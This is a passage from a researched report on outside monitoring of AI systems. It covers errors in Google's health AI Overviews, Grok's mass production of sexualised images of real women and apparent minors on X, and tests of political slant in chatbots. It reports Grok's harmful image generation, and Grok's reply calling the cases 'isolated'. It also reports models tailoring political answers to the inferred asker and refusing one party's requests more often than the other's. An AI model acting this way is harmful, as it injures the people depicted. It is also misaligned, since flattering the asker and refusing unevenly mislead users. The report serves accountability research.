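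The tester also has to repeat each search. If a search normally produces an overview four times in five, a single result without one means little. Five such results in a row would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 tries, if the searches are independent.

In April 2025 Hu and colleagues ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care and found, in the code of the results pages, 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. Many of the hidden overviews contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material, and about 16% were barely relevant to the search, compared with 1% of the visible ones. Google was evidently filtering out some bad answers long before the Guardian's story. Testers can also use the hidden text to tell whether Google suppressed an answer or never generated one.

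### Six months of private notice

Google had known about the liver example since the previous summer. The British Liver Trust spotted the fault in early 2025. The charities' report quoted the search word for word and also included the pancreatic cancer advice. According to Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*, the report reached Google in July 2025. The charities asked Google to suspend AI summaries on health topics in the UK until it fixed the problems. They did not publish the report at the time or set a deadline for publishing it.

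The liver overview was still there in January 2026 and disappeared within ten days of the Guardian's first article. This is good evidence that press coverage prompted the removal, because the company, the search and the complaint had been the same for six months. Google may already have been working on a fix, but the timing would be a remarkable coincidence. The evidence that the Guardian brought about these two removals is much stronger than the evidence that it brought about any wider improvement.

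The Guardian gave the charities an audience they lacked. British Liver Trust (2026) says that hundreds of media outlets worldwide picked up the story. The charities gave the Guardian expertise and, it seems, some of its examples. A reporter without medical training could easily have accepted the liver figures as correct.

Health charities also have an interest in how Google presents medical information. More than six in ten reported fewer visits to their websites since the summaries appeared, and they want Google to favour verified British sources. The Patient Information Forum, which coordinated the campaign, runs a certification scheme for such sources. These interests are a reason to have people outside the campaign grade the summaries, though they don't make Google's answer about the liver any less flawed.

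One charity, the MS Society, corrected an overview without Google's help. It noticed that the summary treated two distinct forms of multiple sclerosis as successive stages of the disease. It published a web page answering the question the overview had got wrong, and the overview then gave the right answer. The charity had found the error by chance, and the report says that charities don't have the resources to keep searching for such errors.

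### Health searches later in 2026

In late January, the Guardian also covered SE Ranking's study of 50,807 German health searches. SE Ranking sells tools for tracking AI Overviews. Overviews appeared on more than 82% of the searches, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Health AI Overviews Cite YouTube More Than Any Hospital Site*. YouTube was the most cited site, with 4.43% of all citations (SE Ranking's *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* gives the full count). Google replied that hospitals and licensed doctors also publish on YouTube. That is a fair answer, because counting citations to each site doesn't show whether the cited videos were any good.

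In March the Guardian reported that Google had dropped "What People Suggest", a search feature that used AI to present health tips from members of the public. Google said it was simplifying the search page and that the decision had nothing to do with quality or safety, according to Patient Information Forum's *Google announces AI health initiatives* (2026). The Guardian's investigation may have contributed, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

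Overviews did become more accurate on general facts. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that they answered 85% of factual questions correctly in October and 91% in February, in tests the AI company Oumi ran for *The New York Times*. The questions weren't specifically about health. The Guardian's investigation came between the two rounds of tests, but so did Google's switch from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, which is a much likelier cause of the improvement.

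Google does not seem to have withdrawn overviews from health searches generally. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found that they appeared for 96.4% of 3,611 health questions in mid-September 2026. Google had launched the feature in France in July. In October, *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google* (Mendès France, 2026) reported that 24 out of 24 overviews recommended a book on Lyme disease by Christian Perronne without a warning. Perronne promotes a theory of chronic Lyme disease that 24 medical societies reject.

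### Were the examples typical?

Google mainly objected that a handful of bad answers misrepresents the usual quality of its overviews. Google is right that the Guardian's examples can't provide an error rate, because the reporters didn't draw a random sample of health searches, and some of the examples matched faults that charities had already collected. Ten bad overviews, for example, could come from 20 searches or 2,000. But Google didn't specify in its press statements what percentage it meant by "vast majority" either.

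Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations published by OpenAI. Physicians had written separate marking criteria for each question, and an AI model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers. On a sample of answers that physicians also marked, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly better than the physicians agreed with one another.

| Measure | Overviews graded | Result |
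|---|---|---|
| Passed a general check for factual errors | 861 | 93.4% |
| Urged medical care with suitable urgency in emergencies | 413 | 94.9% |
| Contained a specific error or harmful claim that physicians had listed in advance | 2,065 | 22.2% |
| Accuracy points earned | 3,016 | 54.2% |
| Completeness points earned | 2,922 | 21.6% |

The first two rows support Google. The third is much worse, and sampling error is only about two points either way. Even among the overviews that had passed the general check, 28% contained an error or harmful claim that physicians had warned about. Answers lost accuracy points for omissions as well as errors, and omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost, so the 54.2% doesn't mean that barely half the answers were right.

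This helps explain why Google's clinicians and the charities disagreed so sharply about the same summaries. The liver figures were accurate for adult men, so they might well pass a general check for factual errors, but they would fail a physician's criteria that required a warning that people with serious liver disease can have normal results.

Google also defended its answers by pointing to the quality of the websites they cited, but citations were a poor guide to accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported only 57% of the cited statements that could be checked. An overview's score for accuracy and completeness was unrelated to how well its sources supported it, and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest.

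Hu and colleagues also compared overviews with featured snippets on 322 results pages that showed both. The two were inconsistent on about a third of the pages, and on roughly 20% they contradicted each other outright or gave figures that didn't match. If at least one was wrong on each page in that 20%, and the two features were equally accurate, each was wrong on at least 10% of all the pages. Some mismatches may be harmless, such as figures for babies of different ages.

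The HealthBench results don't give an error rate for everyday searches. Half the questions were longer than 31 words, and the 22.2% figure covers only cases where physicians had anticipated a particular mistake. The main findings held for shorter questions, but physicians had written the criteria with longer AI answers in mind. Agnoli and colleagues warn against treating the scores as absolute measures of quality.

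Average scores also don't settle whether Google should have shown the liver summary. A company whose health answers are mostly accurate may still need to fix a dangerous one, particularly if it answers a common question. No one knows how many people such answers have harmed. Menczer (2026) points out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI advice injures someone, no record of it exists outside the platform.

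A newspaper could publish examples, as the Guardian did, and also estimate how often the overviews fail. It could draw 200 health searches at random from a public set of real queries, save each overview in full and have clinicians grade them against criteria written beforehand. At a failure rate of around 20%, the margin of error would be five or six points either way. Saving the full overviews would also address Google's complaint about incomplete screenshots. Repeating the grading six months later would show whether anything had changed, but paying the clinicians again would be expensive.

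## Grok's sexualised images: what outside counts showed and what X changed

Outsiders could study Grok's images without prompting the chatbot because it had already posted millions of them publicly. The Guardian, by contrast, had to run its own searches to study Google's health summaries.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and also owns the social network X. Grok has its own account there, and users can tag it in a reply to anyone's post. In late December 2025, X began letting users ask Grok to edit the photo in a post without the poster's permission, and Grok published the result in the same thread. Many users asked for pictures of real women, and sometimes children, with less clothing or in sexual poses, and Grok often produced them.

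Making a fake of this kind used to require a specialised tool and a photograph, and the maker had to generate the image in private and then post it somewhere else. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that Grok on X combined these steps into one public request.

Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* article, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

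### The first count

AI Forensics, which had helped test Bing Chat on elections in 2023, published the first large count on 5 January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users, all from 25 December to 1 January. Bouchaud applied no content filter and had one of Google's Gemini models describe each image.

Fifty-three percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people were women. Gemini classified 2% of the images as showing people aged 18 or younger. Only 6% showed public figures, so most of the people pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

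The 2% figure includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and people in any kind of clothing. Bouchaud looked through those images by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is about one image in 670, which would still mean thousands of images at Grok's volume in early January.

In the original report, a second AI model classed at least a quarter of the 50,000 posts as image requests. Many of the others were probably ordinary questions, but AI Forensics later described all 50,000 as requests for images.

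An image of someone in minimal attire wasn't necessarily made without consent, since some users ask for edits of their own photographs or for pictures of imaginary people. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to posts written by someone else. This suggests that most edits altered other people's photographs, but the figures cover all requests to Grok, not just those for images.

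### Two estimates of the total

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that X had sued over earlier research, published a larger estimate on 22 January. *The New York Times* published its own estimate the same day.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 or 9 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
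| People counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The CCDH's smaller sample doesn't explain the difference. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count as 12,995 out of 20,000, so the sampling error is less than one percentage point. The dates don't explain much of the difference either, because 41% of the CCDH's larger total would still be only 1.9 million.

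Counting only women accounts for more of the 24-point gap between the estimates. If women made up 81% of the images the CCDH counted as sexualised, as they did of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, then about 53% of everything Grok posted was a sexualised image of a woman. That would explain about half of the gap.

Different definitions probably explain most of the remaining difference between the two estimates. The CCDH counted images of anyone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing, including swimwear. The *Times* used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, checked a selection by hand and aimed for a conservative figure. Neither estimate separates consensual images from non-consensual ones, so the CCDH's total would include a picture like Musk's of himself in a bikini.

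*Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Dupré, 2026) reports a third count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. The *Times* estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour and the CCDH's at about 11,400. The counts differ widely, but all three show that the cases were not rare.

The CCDH also estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children. It found 101 in its sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Errors in judging age could widen that range considerably. The figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and classing an image as sexualised is not a legal finding that it is abuse material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) therefore goes beyond the CCDH's estimate when it refers to "at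 least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material.

### X's response in January

The earliest reply was chatbot output, not a statement from xAI. Kotaku reported that a 1 January reply to a user from the Grok account referred to "isolated cases" of images showing minors in minimal clothing. The chatbot had no obvious access to data on how many cases there were.

Musk first responded with a laughing emoji. The next day he blamed users, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He also called attempts to stop the images an "excuse for censorship", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026).

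The table combines Dupré's timeline with the one in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), plus the dates of the later announcements.

| Date | X, xAI and Musk | Monitors and journalists | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Musk posts a laughing emoji | | French prosecutors promise an investigation; India gives X 72 hours to report on its countermeasures |
| 3 January | Musk warns users | | Malaysia announces an investigation |
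| 5 January | | AI Forensics publishes its count | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, demands an explanation by 9 January |
| 7 January | | Wired and AI Forensics report explicit images on Grok's own site | |
| 8 January | | | The European Commission orders X to keep its Grok records until the end of 2026 |
| 9 January | X limits image generation to paying subscribers | | Ofcom's deadline expires |
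| 10–12 January | | | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom opens an investigation |
| 14 January | X announces a block on edits of real people in revealing clothing | | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 22 January | | The *Times* and the CCDH publish their estimates | |
| 26 January | | | The European Commission opens an investigation |

Some sources date the subscriber limit to 8 January and the block to 15 January, probably because of time zones.

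The subscriber limit left paying users free to make the same images. AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". Payment details make users easier to identify, which may have deterred some subscribers, but others continued to make sexualised images from women's photographs.

The block of 14 January applied to everyone on X, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X said the Grok account would no longer, worldwide, edit images of real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to stop users generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images were illegal.

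### How far the number fell on X

AI Forensics found that by 13–14 January, fewer than 10% of the images Grok posted showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. Its policy brief doesn't give the size of the second sample, but such a large fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of the fall apparently came before X announced the block. X may have switched on filters earlier than it said, paying users may have wanted different pictures, or the novelty may have been wearing off. The subscriber limit alone would have reduced the number of images, but not necessarily changed what they showed.

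A rough calculation separates the two effects. Verified users made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. Suppose Grok had been posting 100 images an hour, 53 of them showing minimal attire. If only the verified users had continued, at the same rate and with the same share of minimal attire, about 12 of their 22 images would have shown it. Because the share actually fell below 10%, the number would have been closer to two. This probably exaggerates the fall, since some users will have subscribed to keep making images.

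Stopping new images also did not remove the old ones. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The block was partly a narrow fix. A week later Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced somewhat less revealing versions. The Verge found that Grok would still undress men, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Because most of the reported victims were women, testers might have used only photographs of women and missed this.

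### Grok's own website and app

The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate website and app. On 15 January several news organisations reported that both still produced realistic nude images of real people, including for users in the UK. AI Forensics then analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the "overwhelming majority" contained nudity or sexual activity.

That finding doesn't give a failure rate, because some of the content was allowed. In August 2025 xAI had launched a "Spicy Mode" that let users of the site make adult content, so a nude picture of an imaginary adult there was an intended output. AI Forensics said the conversations also included deepfakes (realistic AI-made images of real people) of politicians. The stronger evidence of a fault was that some images showed people who appeared to be minors. The group reported these to the French authorities but didn't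 say how many it had found.

Outsiders can count images much less reliably on Grok's own site and app than on X, because images made there stay private unless the user shares them. Some users who could no longer make sexual images on X presumably moved to the site or app. If they did, the fall measured on X overstates the overall fall, and nobody outside xAI can say by how much.

### Publicity and government pressure

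Publicity alone doesn't seem to have worried X much in the first week. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, though he didn't mention the images. If the scandal was bringing in traffic, X had less reason to act quickly than IBM or Microsoft had after the Gender Shades audit.

The outside counts also came too late to start the official response. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reports that the French government called the images "clearly illegal" on 2 January. AI Forensics published nothing until three days later. The images were public, so politicians, reporters and victims could already see the problem. The two biggest estimates appeared eight days after X announced its block, so they can't have caused it.

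Government pressure fits the dates better. X introduced the subscriber limit as Ofcom's deadline arrived. It announced the broader block after two countries had cut off access to Grok and Ofcom had opened an investigation that could bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California opened its investigation the same day, too late to have prompted the work on the block. X also promised extra blocking wherever the images were illegal, which is further evidence that it had the law in mind.

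Even the gaps in X's fix roughly matched gaps in the law. Ofcom explained in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the act mainly covers content that users share or find through search. AI Forensics likewise noted that the EU's Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's website and app.

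But a company that cared only about its reputation might have made the same distinction between X and the app, because images on X were visible to everyone while images in the app were mostly private. The law also doesn't easily explain why X applied its main block worldwide, including in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described government intervention there as limited. A single worldwide filter may have been easier to run.

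So the January change is weak evidence that monitoring works without state pressure, though monitoring helped produce that pressure. Shortly before Ofcom opened its investigation, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down child abuse images, said Grok had produced sexualised images of children, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). However, Ofcom had contacted X a week earlier. The AI Forensics counts were most clearly useful after the first outcry, when they showed that the number had fallen on X and that the problem continued elsewhere.

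Testers could partly separate the effect of the law from that of publicity by checking whether X's extra blocking differed between countries where the images are legal and countries where they aren't. They would need photographs of people who had agreed to take part because in the UK, for instance, it has been illegal since 6 February to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. Another advantage of studying images that are already public is that researchers don't have to make any.

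### Retests in 2026

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after X announced its restrictions. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) found that the chatbot still sometimes made sexualised images of people, even when the reporters told it that the subjects did not consent. The Grok account on X was producing fewer of these images than before, so the restrictions had some effect there.

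Fontana and colleagues then measured what remained on X. From 19 February to 27 March they used ten accounts to load the public page of Grok's replies at random times, and collected about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve images from 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where Grok had complied with a user's request for a sexualised image of a real person. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the conversations with retrievable images.

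In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so consent was possible. Leaving these out barely changes the result. The problem continued throughout the five weeks, with the daily share above 4% on several days and slightly above 6% on one.

The 3% can't be compared directly with the earlier figures of 53% and "below 10%", because those counted everyone in minimal attire, whether or not the person was real or a user had explicitly asked for a sexual image. Fontana and colleagues had no data from before the restrictions, so they couldn't say whether the problem had grown or shrunk. Still, the definitions would have to differ enormously to explain the whole gap between 3% and the CCDH's 65%, and AI Forensics had already found a steep fall using the same measure both times.

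The true share may also have been higher than 3%. The human reviewer looked only at conversations that the model had flagged, and the researchers checked just 100 of the unflagged ones. A check of that size can't rule out that the model missed one case in every 100 unflagged conversations, which would raise the share to about 4%. The retrievable images may also have been milder than the missing ones, some of which X or their owners had probably removed.

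A small group of users made most of the images. The confirmed cases came from 839 people. The 170 who did it more than once accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20%. X could have removed a fifth of the known cases by suspending nine accounts, provided those users didn't return under other names. This would have been much easier than retraining a model, but it would not have stopped the other 830 users.

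The researchers had first asked X for data under the Digital Services Act, which gives researchers the right to request public data on risks such as this one. X refused in late 2025, so they used their own accounts, which probably broke X's rules. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X also refused a request from AlgorithmWatch. X could have settled much of the uncertainty by giving researchers comparable samples from before and after 14 January.

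IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that in June WIRED examined hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women. The material disappeared after WIRED asked about it. WIRED's inquiry clearly got results, but the fix removed only the reported examples.

Researchers also told WIRED that filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced "undressing" images of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the filters. Grok was still more permissive than its rivals, which suggests that better safeguards were possible. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude all blocked the prompts WIRED tried, while Gemini blocked one and complied with another.

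### What regulators have found

Canada's privacy commissioner was the first to reach a final finding, concluding in a report published around the time of WIRED's test that xAI had broken privacy law by launching the tool without suitable safeguards. xAI replied that it had since added technical blocks and extra checks, but the commissioner said the companies "have not, to date, demonstrated the effectiveness of these safeguards". Outside counts suggested that the safeguards had worked to some extent on X, but couldn't show whether they had worked for images made in private, which xAI could measure.

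Ofcom's investigation was still open at its last update on 14 October, and the regulator had not issued even a provisional finding that X had broken the law. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes see pornography on X. X fixed the fault immediately after Ofcom raised it. It is much easier to tell who prompted this fix than who prompted the changes in January, although the fault was not directly connected with the Grok reports. Ofcom then narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content.

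The European Commission had also not announced an outcome by 3 December, when Vergnolle published an analysis of X's compliance with the Digital Services Act. X had filed three of the annual risk reports the Act requires, without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, it described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week, but Vergnolle questions whether adding rules is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones.

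## Political slant in chatbots: rival measurements and the developers' own tests

Political slant is harder to monitor than factual errors, such as a wrong voting deadline, because there is often no correct answer to check against. If a user asks whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, testers can check the chatbot's facts about executions, but they can't look up what it should recommend, or whether it should recommend anything.

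Testers may disagree about whether a chatbot should always give both sides. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) tested chatbots for The Washington Post. Google's Gemini gave both sides even on whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, and was the only model to offer an argument for conquest. A tester who rewards balance would mark Gemini up for this, but one who thinks some proposals deserve no defence would mark it down. The middle ground also differs between countries. Most Americans support the death penalty, which every member of the European Union has abolished.

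Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges that people don't agree on what political bias is or how to measure it. Testers usually give the model a political questionnaire, ask people from different parties to rate its answers, or make the same request from opposing political viewpoints and compare the responses.

### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test. It has 62 statements and places whoever answers them on two scales, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian, as *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire, works in a similar way. One of its questions is whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. "Yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive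 in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared models' answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. If d is the difference between two answers, their agreement is:

100 × (1 − (d ÷ 100)²)

A model that answers "rather yes" to a question on the minimum wage scores 94 for agreement with a politician who said "yes" and 44 with one who said "no". Averaging these scores over all the questions and all of a party's members shows which party the model is closest to. All 66 models, whether American, Chinese or European, came out left of the average member of parliament.

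Many earlier studies had also placed chatbots on the left, but the method has problems. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave different answers when testers let them reply freely instead of forcing them to choose an option, and also when testers reworded the statements.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply, varying only who appeared to be asking. They compared the models' answers with those of real voters.

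| How the asker is introduced | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 70–77% |
| As a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| As a conservative Republican | 14–43% |

A one-sentence introduction therefore turned all six models from left-leaning to right-leaning. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models were giving answers the asker would like even without an introduction. When asked who was probably posing the questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. They also predicted that an asker who gave no introduction would want the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

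The swing is well established, but the explanation for it is less certain. Törnberg and Schimmel argue against a fixed ideology partly because the models that began furthest left also moved furthest right. With only six models, that correlation could be due to chance, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right. Models' explanations of their own answers are also unreliable, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, a questionnaire score describes how a chatbot answers a stranger who seems to be running a survey, and it may answer quite differently when a user has mentioned being a Republican.

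Barmettler also gave models the official booklets for 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. The eight models in the main analysis had leaned left on Smartvote, but most now agreed most closely with the centre and centre-right parties. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 points, compared with six for the centre-right FDP. Part of the fall comes from having two possible answers instead of four. Some models may also have memorised the results, since the referendums went back to 2021, and GPT-5.4 matched the result in 47 of the 48.

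Grok voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate. A test with only progressive proposals would have made it look right-wing. Gemini refused to vote 98% of the time in the main German-language test, so Barmettler left it out of the comparison.

### Ratings by Democrats and Republicans

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked the public to judge chatbots' political slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The respondents compared anonymous answers in pairs and rated their slant, producing 180,126 ratings, or 18 per respondent, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

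For example, a respondent might read two answers about Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate election spending. One answer says the court should overturn the decision, and the other gives arguments for both sides. If only Republicans think the first answer leans left, their own politics might explain the result, but if Democrats agree, the answer is probably slanted, at least by American standards.

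Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

These ratings measure perception, and readers may see a true but unwelcome fact as slanted. The researchers reply that most of their questions involved conflicts of values that facts can't settle. They also found an easy way to partly reduce the perceived slant. When they instructed models to take a neutral stance, readers rated the answers as more neutral, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

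Schaul reused the study's questions in June 2026, asking each model to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%, according to The Decoder. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but gave left-leaning ones more often. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

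OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce the few one-sided answers Gemini had given. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room to add context than the test's 30-word limit allowed. That limit is tight, but Gemini nearly always fitted in both sides. The Post asked each question five times, found the results fairly stable and published its code, but it tested through the API, not the apps.

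### Paired prompts

Anthropic's own test uses pairs of requests that differ only in their political side. One prompt might ask for an argument in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policies, and the other for one in favour of the Republicans'. An AI grader compares the two answers. If the chatbot writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, it gets a low score for even-handedness. The test also records whether the chatbot mentions opposing views and whether it refuses.

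In November 2025 Anthropic published results for 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, which was an obvious conflict of interest, though it reported that two rivals scored higher than its own models. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Claude on 92% of the even-handedness judgements. Human graders in a similar exercise had agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But two AI models can agree because they make the same mistakes. GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the prompt had asked.

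Anthropic tested Claude with the standing instructions it uses in its app, which tell it to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. This may have lowered GPT-5's score, since Anthropic says such instructions can make a substantial difference, although Gemini scored highest without them.

Outsiders can check this because Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions. In April 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It was also working with three outside organisations, including the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a wider review of how its models handle free expression.

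*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) reports that by October the score had reached 99% for all three of Anthropic's newest models in the test. The Stochastic Parrot, a largely automated website, also ran 36 pairs of mirrored prompts of its own, with graders from outside Anthropic, and two Claude models passed between 34 and 36 of them. These results are compatible with true rates from 82% to 100%, so they neither confirm the 99% nor cast doubt on it. The site also asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to write an email to a neighbour, ten times in a Republican version and ten times in a Democratic one. The model declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from a single pair of prompts.

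### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's test, describes a test of about 500 prompts. Each of 100 topics has five prompts, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the mild conservative prompt is a question about the biggest costs of an open border with Mexico, and the charged conservative one opens with the claim that the country "is being invaded".

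An AI grader scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's anger or slant
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing without a good reason

OpenAI's older models scored as high as 0.138 for bias, and the company said its two GPT-5 models had reduced bias by about 30%. Charged liberal prompts led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI used GPT-5, one of the new models being evaluated, to grade the answers.

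OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses in that traffic had nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of Claude's US conversations touched on politics or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar, fewer than one in 500 of its political responses showed bias under OpenAI's standard.

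That is far from the 80% in Schaul's test. OpenAI's grader also penalises one-sided answers, so the difference probably comes from the questions, the word limit and the lack of ChatGPT's usual instructions. Outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI published only sample prompts and a simplified outline of the grading instructions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) calls the company a leader in this kind of testing but gives no newer scores.

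### Comparing the tests

Two more studies from October 2026 reached opposite conclusions about GPT. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) covers about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues, in formats from analyses to social media posts. Researchers compared each text's position with those of the parties in that autumn's election. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT stood out for its neutral, balanced texts. Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender.

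Convovo, a research and design studio, asked GPT and Grok to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races and told them not to hedge. GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested the API, not ChatGPT.

| Test | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
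|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization Research Lab: ratings by Americans, 2025 | Most slanted | Seen as left-leaning, like nearly all models | Most neutral | Seen as left-leaning, like nearly all models |
| Anthropic: even-handed pairs, 2025 | 89% | 94–95% | 97% | 96% |
| Schaul: 30-word answers, 2026 | 80% only left-leaning | 43% only left-leaning | Over 90% both sides | Most right-leaning answers, but more left-leaning ones |
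| Chalmers University of Technology: texts on Swedish issues, 2026 | Mostly neutral | Near the centre | Near the centre | Deviated on some issues |
| Bot Mutiny: forced choice of candidate, 2026 | 97% Democrat | Not tested | Not tested | 92% Republican |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot can score highly on paired prompts by writing equally good essays for both parties, and still take the left-leaning side when a user asks an open question, so Claude's 95% and its 43% can both be right. Forced choices make small preferences look nearly unanimous, because a model that leans slightly towards the Democrats in every race will pick the Democrat every time. Gemini did well in all three American tests that included it, so its reputation for balance doesn't depend on one method.

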